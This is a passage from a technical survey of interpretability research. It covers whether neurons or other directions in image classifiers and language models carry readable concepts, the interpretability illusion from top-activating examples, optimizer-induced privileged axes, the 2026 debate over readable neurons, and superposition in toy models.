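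The rotation does not change the network's answers, because Bau and colleagues applied it to the layer's finished activations and the rest of the network can undo it before doing anything else. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn from rotated activations when nothing undoes the rotation first. They froze AlexNet's lower layers and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9 per cent with the original activations and 51.7 per cent with rotated ones. They also repeated the random rotation ten times on each of two further versions of AlexNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

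A network can classify equally well whether or not its units match human concepts, and AlexNet's units match them much more often than its accuracy requires. How often they match also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of concept detectors while accuracy rose from about 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

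The result has two important limits. First, a unit gets no credit for responding to something outside the 1,197 concepts, including anything people have no word for. Second, a random direction in a layer of 256 units mixes all of them, with a typical weight of about 1/16 each. Neurons did better than these mixtures, but they might not do better than well-chosen mixtures of a few units.

### Why top-activating examples flatter any direction

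Zhou and colleagues searched the rotated AlexNet layer for the direction that best detected heads. The image patches that activated this direction most were highly consistent, but over the whole dataset it matched the labelled heads less well than the best single unit did. Someone who saw only the top patches would have had no reason to prefer the unit, which helps explain how the rows of images in Szegedy and colleagues' paper could look so convincing.

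This can happen with almost any direction, because when similar texts lie close together, some group of them always lies farthest out in whichever direction we look. Suppose a layer's activations put recipes near the point (4, 1), football reports near (3, 3) and contracts near (1, 4). Recipes have the highest values along the A axis, about 4, and contracts have the highest along the B axis. Along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), football reports have a value of about 4.2 and the other two groups about 3.5, so the top ten texts are all about football. Each of the three directions seems to stand for a topic, but the example assumes only that similar texts have similar activations, so the network need not use any of these directions.

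The example also implies that a direction's apparent meaning depends on which texts we search. In a collection without recipes, football reports would be at the top of the A axis, and neuron A would seem to be a football neuron.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that a neuron in the language model BERT can seem to have a different meaning in each collection of text. The paper examines BERT's final-layer state at the marker that opens each text. This state is a list of 768 numbers, and the paper calls each coordinate a neuron, although no activation function acts on these coordinates one at a time. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the top sentences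 from novels, people were pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had searched only one of these collections would have been confident in a clear explanation of neuron 221.

To find out how common this is, the researchers showed two annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether they could see a pattern. Each set contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, the ten that most activated a random direction, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or random.

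| What the ten sentences were | Sets examined | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections of text in the study, a single neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

The near-tie between neurons and random directions is weak evidence that meaning is in the space, because a test that four out of five random directions pass is poorly suited to detecting whether neurons are better. The result fits the rotation argument, since these coordinates have no ReLU to privilege them, but it is more informative about top-ten lists than about BERT.

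Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, each collection covers only a narrow slice of English, and the slices occupy different parts of BERT's activation space, so a linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its activations. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together within each slice, as in the recipe example. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. The share of sets in which an annotator found a pattern ranged from little more than half to nearly all.

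They tested whether closeness explains the patterns by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances between each of those sentences and its nearest neighbours in the full space. If a pattern comes from one tight cluster, the two sets of distances should be similar. The sets overlapped more for directions in which annotators had found a pattern, with an average score of 0.026 against 0.010 for the others. Both scores are low on a scale that goes up to 1, so tight clusters probably don't fully explain the patterns.

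Unusual sentences could also partly explain the patterns. In the Quora collection, the 1 per cent of sentences farthest from the rest accounted for 48 per cent of all top-ten places, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the patterns persisted when the researchers excluded the outlying sentences.

A top-ten list also covers only 0.006 per cent of the 164,246 sentences in the Quora collection. When Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the whole range of activations, they found directions with a stable meaning. They divided the sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from band to band. If the order of the bands were random, this would happen 1.7 per cent of the time. In any one collection, it happened for 23 to 30 per cent of the pairs of neurons and words. It happened in all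 four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairs, far more often than chance would produce. Some of BERT's neurons therefore track something across different kinds of text, although a list of top sentences is not a good way to find out what.

### Directions that beat the neurons

Comparing neurons with random directions is a weak test. If the superposition hypothesis holds, the directions that matter are neither the axes nor random, and one has to search for them. Klindt and colleagues searched for them in an early layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. They clustered the layer's activations with K-means, a standard algorithm that places a chosen number of centres so that each activation is close to one of them, and treated each centre as a direction. The layer has 256 neurons, and the main comparison used 256 clusters.

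They scored each neuron and each direction with an interpretability index, which is the average similarity between the five images that activate it most:

II(u) = average of sim(xⱼ, xₖ) over the top five images for direction u

Here sim is an automatic measure of how alike two images look. It was checked against human judgment using an existing experiment in which people saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron and guessed which of two new images also does. In ResNet50's early layers, sim agreed with people's choices fairly well, scoring up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lower in later layers, so the comparison uses an early one.

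The cluster directions scored higher than the neurons. A sparse autoencoder's directions also scored higher than the neurons, but by a smaller margin. The sum of two neurons' activations was usually harder to interpret, but for a good fraction of pairs it was easier to interpret than either neuron alone. Klindt and colleagues found similar results in recordings from the visual cortex of macaques.

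The index uses only the top five images, which probably favours the clusters somewhat. K-means puts its centres where many similar activations lie, and images with similar activations in an early layer tend to look alike, so the method tends to pick directions that score well on the index. But the researchers also repeated the guessing task with images of middling activation, where a misleading set of top images gives less of an advantage. Both neurons and clusters became harder to predict, but the clusters were still easier to predict than the neurons. Points partway between two cluster centres scored much lower than the centres, which is evidence against the idea that all places in the space are equally meaningful, although Klindt and colleagues didn't specifically test random directions.

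A more serious problem is that the clusters also beat the neurons in an untrained network. Random weights already place similar-looking images near each other, and a clustering method can find those groups. Training did change what the images in a group had in common, from mostly colour to more often the kind of object. Still, the clusters' lead over the neurons can't by itself show that the network learned to store features along those directions. The lead shows which directions people can describe, but is little evidence of which ones the network uses.

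Bau and colleagues found that neurons are much easier to match with human concepts than random directions are. Klindt and colleagues found that directions chosen by a search are easier to interpret than neurons. These findings about image classifiers are compatible because the neurons could be a better-than-average set of directions without being the best one.

### Special axes in the residual stream

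Language models have unusual axes in the residual stream, although the rotation argument implies that they should not show even a modest preference for individual axes there. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, a large one would be spread over all the coordinates, and in a stream with 1,280 coordinates each would hold only about 1/36 of its length.

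Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with a stream of that size. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates that sometimes went above 6 or below −6. To measure the effect without picking a cut-off, they used kurtosis, the average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴ over the coordinates x of a single activation, where μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation. The fourth power gives extreme values a very large influence, so a list of 99 zeros and a single 1 has a kurtosis of about 98. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but it was almost exactly 3 when the researchers measured the same activations along randomly rotated axes.

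They then tried to eliminate possible causes:

- Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block reads it, treats the coordinates slightly differently from other directions. The researchers trained a model with a version that doesn't, and the extreme values were at least as large.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating a finished model barely changed its performance.

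In a further experiment, they put a fixed random rotation between the stream and the blocks during training. The model learned just as well, which suggests that transformers don't need special axes. The extreme values moved from the axes of the stream to the axes in which the blocks compute.

This left the training algorithm as the most likely cause. Adam, the algorithm most language model developers have used, gives each weight its own step size. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (how much the loss changes with that weight) and of the gradient's square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) attributes the dependence on axes to the squaring, because squaring each coordinate and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring.

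Suppose the gradient for two weights is (0.8, 0.6). Ordinary gradient descent takes a step in exactly the opposite direction, however we draw the axes. On Adam's first step, the two averages are the gradient and its square, so dividing the first by the square root of the second turns both 0.8 and 0.6 into 1, and the step goes along the diagonal. If we had drawn the axes so that the same gradient was (1, 0), Adam's step would have gone straight along the gradient instead. Singh observed the resulting separation in transformers, using two copies of a model that differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Gradient descent keeps such copies equivalent, but Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine what the heads attend to were 56 per cent apart.

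Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran the direct comparison that Elhage and colleagues had not. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with a form of gradient descent. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed around 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the two runs differed in more than whether the optimizer depended on the model's axes. But *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also reports fewer outliers with gradient descent in an image classifier that both algorithms train at similar speeds. The most telling evidence is from *From Attention to Activation* (2024), which introduces a variant of Adam that computes its averages along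 rotated axes. The variant keeps Adam's separate step sizes but does not tie them to the model's own coordinates, and the outliers almost disappear.

Adam is therefore very likely the main reason some coordinates grow so large. In LLaMA-2-7B, for example, *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) identifies one coordinate of the stream that stands out in the attention output of all 32 layers. But a large coordinate need not be meaningful. High kurtosis shows that the axes differ from other directions, but it doesn't show whether they are easier to match with a concept.

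De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this on the residual streams of 12 language models. Other researchers that year compared MLP neurons with random directions. De Varda's team chose targets such as whether a sentence is grammatical, how pleasant a word's meaning is, or the activity of a unit in another language model. For each target, they picked the single axis whose values correlated with it most strongly, then measured that correlation on held-out sentences or words. This avoids the problem with top-ten lists because every held-out example counts, not just the extreme ones. They then repeated the procedure with randomly rotated axes.

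The original axes did slightly better than random ones. When the targets were units of other language models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones, and the original axes did better in all 12 comparisons. For linguistic properties, their average advantage was between 0.02 and 0.05. When the targets were brain responses of people reading sentences, rotating the axes reduced the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The advantage over random axes was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training. De Varda and colleagues consider the Adam optimizer a possible source, perhaps because it tends to make individual coordinates of the residual stream respond to the same inputs as a few MLP neurons, but they didn't test this.

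De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that would give the highest correlations. The rotated axes correlated much more strongly than the original ones with linguistic properties and with the units of other models, and a single rotation worked for all 16 linguistic tasks. This doesn't make the rotated axes the model's true features. The researchers chose the 16 tasks, and a stream with hundreds of coordinates has more than enough axes to line up a different one with each task. A different list of tasks might well lead to a different rotation. In image classifiers, according to earlier work the researchers cite, the original axes come much closer to the best rotation. They suggest that language may require a model to use the same activations for many purposes, from grammar to meaning, which would make it harder to give each feature its own axis.

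## Are the neurons of language models readable units after all?

The slight advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for the residual stream's axes is weak evidence about the neurons inside MLP blocks, because the residual stream has no activation function of its own. MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, but for several years most interpretability researchers thought they were too mixed to interpret one at a time. In 2026 several groups published evidence against this view. The dispute that followed in October and November was partly about experiments and partly about what should count as "readable".

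### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The neuron for cat faces and car fronts was in InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied closely. In 2019 Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found a circuit there that appeared to spread a car feature over a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) recounts that they took this for superposition. The network seemed to be storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. A network that does this could pack the same features into its neurons in many almost equally good ways, so knowing which features share a neuron would tell us almost nothing.

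Two studies of language models in 2023 seemed to confirm that neurons were the wrong unit. Bricken and colleagues had an annotator rate neurons and sparse autoencoder features from a small one-layer model for interpretability, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. In OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Some researchers still hold the older view. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson started *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* from the premise that each neuron's activation contributes to several features.

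Neither of the 2023 figures directly measures how mixed neurons are. Bricken and colleagues' model had only 512 neurons to represent everything it had learned about text, so its neurons may have been more mixed than those of a larger model. OpenAI's scores were low whenever GPT-4 described a neuron poorly, even if a better description existed.

### Small circuits of neurons

An MLP block multiplies its neuron activations h by a matrix W, the down projection, to get the output m = Wh that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier work that compared "neurons" with SAE features used the coordinates of m. Arora and colleagues used h instead, because the activation function gives h a privileged basis, which m lacks. W mixes the neurons, so one important neuron can change nearly every coordinate of m, and reproducing its effect takes many of those coordinates.

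They tested this on the language model Llama 3.1 8B with four sets of sentences about subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let d be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, the researchers left the circuit's units alone, replaced the activation of every other unit of the same kind with its average over the dataset, and calculated

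faithfulness = (d(C) − d(∅)) / (d(M) − d(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with all those units averaged. If d is 5 for the whole model, 0 with everything averaged and 4.5 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also did the reverse, averaging the circuit's units and leaving the rest alone. If the circuit is complete, this should bring the ratio down to 0.

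Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. SAE features did somewhat better than neurons at first, but the two performed equally well once the researchers changed how they ranked units by importance. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require working out which state a city is in and then naming that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

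The figure of 200 is less surprising given that averaging preserves whatever the test sentences have in common. The model still receives typical activations for a short sentence that is about to need a verb, so the 200 neurons mainly have to supply the difference between singular and plural. Also, finding a small circuit shows that few neurons matter to a task, but not that anyone can describe them.

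Arora and colleagues also chose the tasks in advance. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of neurons without specifying what they should do. They ran ten million texts through Llama 3.1 8B and gave each neuron a score on each text:

|h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. The derivative is the rate at which log p changes with h, so the product roughly estimates how much the prediction depends on the neuron. The researchers collected groups of neurons that repeatedly scored highly on the same texts, then tested each group on new texts by setting activations to zero.

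One group consists of six neurons in six different layers, which favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". To measure its effect, the researchers used the KL divergence

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

where p(w) is the original probability of the next token w, q(w) is its probability after the intervention, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The divergence is 0 when the predictions don't change. On texts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. The researchers then removed almost all of the roughly 86,000 neurons in those six layers, keeping only these six and four others that are important on a large share of all texts. The median divergence was just 0.053.

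Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage. They seem to duplicate one another, so a researcher who removed one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses none of them. It is unclear whether the natural unit here is the neuron or the group.

Most predictions don't yet have even a partial explanation of this kind. On 10.3 per cent of the new texts, some group accounted for what at least one layer contributed to the prediction. When Shilov and colleagues required at least 12 of the model's 32 layers, the figure fell to 3.3 per cent. They suggest that the model may use many neurons at once on the remaining texts, or the search may have missed some groups.

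### "Already clean"

By 2026 Cammarata was at Goodfire, an interpretability company where most of Shilov's co-authors also work. In his essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, he withdraws the classic evidence from InceptionV1. He reports that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that had seemed to hide the car feature, so there is no reason to think the network was storing anything there. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the essay.

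InceptionV1's last layer was the worst case, with almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames problems with the architecture, which newer designs have fixed. In a version with these improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had a neuron for each kind.

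The experiment with sizes is better evidence than the V shape, because the two hypotheses predict different results for it. If networks combine unrelated features when they have too few neurons, the smallest networks should have the most arbitrary mixtures. But Murphy and Medin's argument about similarity implies that someone looking for a property that cats and cars share was bound to find one. The V shape would be a better explanation if it also predicted how the neuron responds to V shapes on other objects.

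Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron extends during training from its first pattern to related ones, and from those to others. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Each step makes sense, but no single property connects the first pattern to the last. So even if Cammarata is right about how neurons come to respond to several things, a short description of the trained neuron may have to be a list. Bricken and colleagues also described a neuron that responds to academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text, and it is hard to see what steps could connect these.

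The essay's most quoted figures are for the language model Qwen3-32B, which has gated neurons, as most current models do. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and outputs

a = SiLU(g) × u

where SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and close to 0 when g is very negative. If g is 4, the neuron outputs about 12 when u is 3 and about −12 when u is −3. It can therefore respond strongly in two opposite ways, and Cammarata counts these two *poles* separately. In preliminary audits, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

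These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff below which the researcher ignores weak activations. One neuron activates strongly for Donald Trump and more weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Each neuron responds to several related things, or to only one if we ignore the weak activations.

The type of cut-off matters too. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in a thousand. The top 1 per cent of its activations then includes every firing, however weak, and nine times as many tokens on which it does not fire. A cut-off at half the neuron's maximum activation would include only the strong firings.

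Poor tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it analysed only earlier words. Cammarata warns against treating the 90 per cent as a precise measurement. When he examined some sets more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small.

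According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings, and thought the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports his view that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

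Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's could both be correct, because describing what a neuron responds to is a small part of explaining how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Potts's objection was fair when the essay appeared, because the essay gave only rough figures from preliminary audits. Nearly four weeks later, Goodfire published a technical paper with more detailed experiments.

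### Do the weak activations matter?

That paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. A *shared expert* also processes every token. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router picked, and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how poor its predictions are, rose by 2.9 per cent.

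This makes it more reasonable to focus on strong activations, where Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons easiest to tell apart. If weak activations contribute little to the model's predictions, a description that ignores them may still cover most of what the neuron does.

But Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included it and found that the original rule keeps about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons. When all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping the rise in loss within the same 2.9 per cent requires 12 per cent of them. That share is higher than 7.8 per cent, but still a small minority.

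inneratom-ai then applied the same loss limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose about 20-fold.

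| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from the test itself. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a rise of 2.9 per cent is a smaller absolute change and a stricter limit. Still, the count is far more than Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons. They looked for the neurons that determine one choice between two verb forms while everything else stays at its average, whereas the replication counted the neurons a model needs for its complete prediction when the rest are set to zero. A complete account of a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model could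 run to hundreds of thousands of lines, even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description.

These results don't show that individual neurons are hard to describe, but a separate finding in the replication is more relevant to that question. Neurons inside experts look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. This could be because the router sends each expert only certain tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with K-means instead of the router in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens. The same may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and inneratom-ai has not run the check there.

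### How good are the new descriptions?

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, rather than relying only on whether the texts that activate it look similar. They then grouped each neuron's firings into *modes* according to these connections. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. Some were still polysemantic, such as a neuron in the paper's appendix with a common mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

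AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. In the detection test, another model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. That result looks much better than those for OpenAI's best descriptions of GPT-2 XL, but the tests aren't equivalent. A description as loose as "places in the western United States" might do very well for a Colorado neuron, because random text rarely mentions such places. Distinguishing passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be a harder test.

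The simulation test is more demanding because it depends on what the neuron does for the model. The researchers removed a neuron, which increased the model's prediction loss, and then replaced its strong activations with values that another model had guessed from the description. Tigges and colleagues report that the guessed values undid about 73 per cent of the loss increase that the best possible replacement could undo. The descriptions were also good enough for writing new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is stronger evidence than a list of top examples, because the description has to work on texts that nobody used to produce it.

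The results may still depend on the choice of texts, as they did for neuron 221 in BERT. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability is most valuable in unfamiliar situations, and suggests testing the descriptions on unusual input such as gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron could have one clear job in ordinary prose and another in these texts.

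To show that neurons are special, researchers also need to compare them with other directions. The paper includes random-direction baselines, but its headline figures of 92.2, 95 and 73 per cent describe neurons alone. For the sparsity result, if we rotated the 4,096 activations at random, the new values would roughly follow a bell curve. The strongest 7.8 per cent would then hold only about 38 per cent of the total squared length, so setting the rest to zero would discard most of the layer's activity. A model that loses little when it keeps only its strongest neurons would probably do much worse with only its strongest random directions.

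It is harder to guess how random directions would do on the description tests. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns about as often in the top sentences for random directions as in those for neurons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several standard methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. So the 95 per cent is evidence for neurons in particular only to the extent that descriptions of random directions score lower.

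### Describing what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, focused on a neuron's output. An MLP neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so the input can change only the size and sign of what the neuron adds. A neuron that fires on unrelated texts might therefore be doing the same thing in all of them.

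*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both a question about a password-cracking program and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to answer "John". Someone who looked only at the topics would call the neuron polysemantic, and an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

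Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so the researchers consider facts distributed but still readable. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

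The "John" neuron has one meaning if we describe what it adds and at least two if we describe the topics that activate it. This helps explain why researchers who started from top-activating texts found so few readable neurons. A count of readable neurons therefore depends on whether researchers describe what activates a neuron or what it adds, as well as on the cut-off for weak activations.

### Would readable neurons be the true features?

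In the stairway-lamp example, every neuron in networks P and Q is readable, but the two networks use different neurons for the same task. So readable neurons can be a good guide to one trained network without being the features every network would learn for the task.

Cammarata's own experiments raise a similar problem. If a small network has one neuron for cars and a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car, the set of features changes with the size of the network. We could call the small network's features coarser versions of the same concepts, which is a plausible kind of recurrence but a looser one than finding the same features in both networks.

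Neurons have better support as units that the network uses. The activation function acts on them, and removing a small group of them can reliably disrupt a particular behaviour. Transcoders provide some further evidence. A transcoder is trained to match an MLP block's output without reference to the block's individual neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons, both in what activates them and in what they add to the residual stream. Across 13 published transcoders, such features made up close to half of all active features in late layers. They were much rarer in early layers, so the support for neurons is uneven even within one model.

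The neuron basis also describes only the MLP blocks. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained transformer near full capacity probably uses something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons. Linsefors reasons that the stream needs compression more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, researchers could read the neurons directly but would still need another set of directions for the stream that connects them.

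Even within the MLP blocks, neurons may be too few for the finest distinctions. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the unit that best detected the phrase and checked whether the text that activated that unit most strongly contained it. Transcoder features passed for 75.6 per cent of the phrases, and neurons for almost none. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, neurons passed for 20.1 per cent. Neurons were still very good at separating texts with a given phrase from texts without it, so the information was available, but hardly any neuron was devoted to a single phrase. The network might represent these phrases as combinations of neurons, in which case the neuron basis leaves out some of the network's features. Or the transcoder might have learned a separate direction for each phrase because doing so was useful, even though the network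 has no such unit.

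## If features outnumber neurons, can they be recovered in only one way?

To judge whether a transcoder's directions for two-word phrases belong to the network, it helps to know how many other sets of directions would describe the same activations equally well. Someone who sees only a layer's activations has to infer both the features and how strongly each one is present. This problem can have one solution or infinitely many, depending on what we assume about the features.

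### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small networks whose features they had chosen themselves. Each network receives a list x of feature strengths, turns it into a shorter list of activations h = Wx, and then tries to recover the strengths:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures h along each of these directions. The vector b is a list of offsets. When two directions are not at right angles, measuring h along one also picks up some of the other feature. This is called *interference*.

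For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A feature with strength 1 then contributes −0.5 to the measurement of each of the others. With no offsets, the results are as follows:

| True strengths | Measured along the three directions | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
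| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers a single active feature perfectly because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. Two active features weaken each other, and the weaker one can disappear. Three equally strong features cancel completely, and Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could then distinguish this input from one with no active features.

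The average size of these errors depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present independently with probability p. The triangle's average squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features an axis each and always guessing the average value of the third produces an error of p(1 − p). If each feature is present in 5 per cent of inputs, the error is about 0.004 for the triangle and 0.048 for the alternative. The two errors are equal when p is one third, and above that, dropping a feature gives the smaller error.

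The nonlinearity is as important as the rarity. Without ReLU, the two readings of −0.5 remain as errors every time a single feature is active, and the triangle costs 1.5p + 1.5p², which is always more than dropping the third feature. Elhage and colleagues express the trade-off for inputs with one active feature of strength 1, when all features are equally important, as

Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

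where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The first sum is the cost of representing features badly or not at all. The second is the cost of interference, and negative overlaps add nothing to it. In the pentagon of five features, neighbouring directions have a positive overlap of about 0.31, so the network also needs a negative offset to cancel the interference. This offset weakens the real signals too, and the network compensates with longer directions.

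Elhage and colleagues also calculated how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. In the triangle, each feature gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds of a dimension. When the researchers trained networks to store 400 features in 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions that correspond to regular shapes: ½ for pairs of opposite directions, ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra and ⅖ for pentagons. They suspect this neatness is partly specific to their toy model, whose features were equally important and occurred independently.

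### One equation, endless solutions

Nobody knows the features of a language model in advance. The linear representation hypothesis gives the search a precise form:

f(x) = A z(x)

- x is an input, such as a text.
- f(x) is the list of d activations that the layer produces for it.
- A is a table of numbers with d rows and M columns. Each column is the direction of one feature, and M may be much larger than d.
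- z(x) is the list of M feature strengths, such as how strongly x is about cats.

Researchers can observe f(x), but they have to infer both A and z, and the equation alone hardly restricts them. We can always let the columns of A be the neuron axes, which makes z(x) the list of neuron activations. We can also turn any solution into others by changing the directions and adjusting the strengths to compensate, as in the earlier rotation examples.

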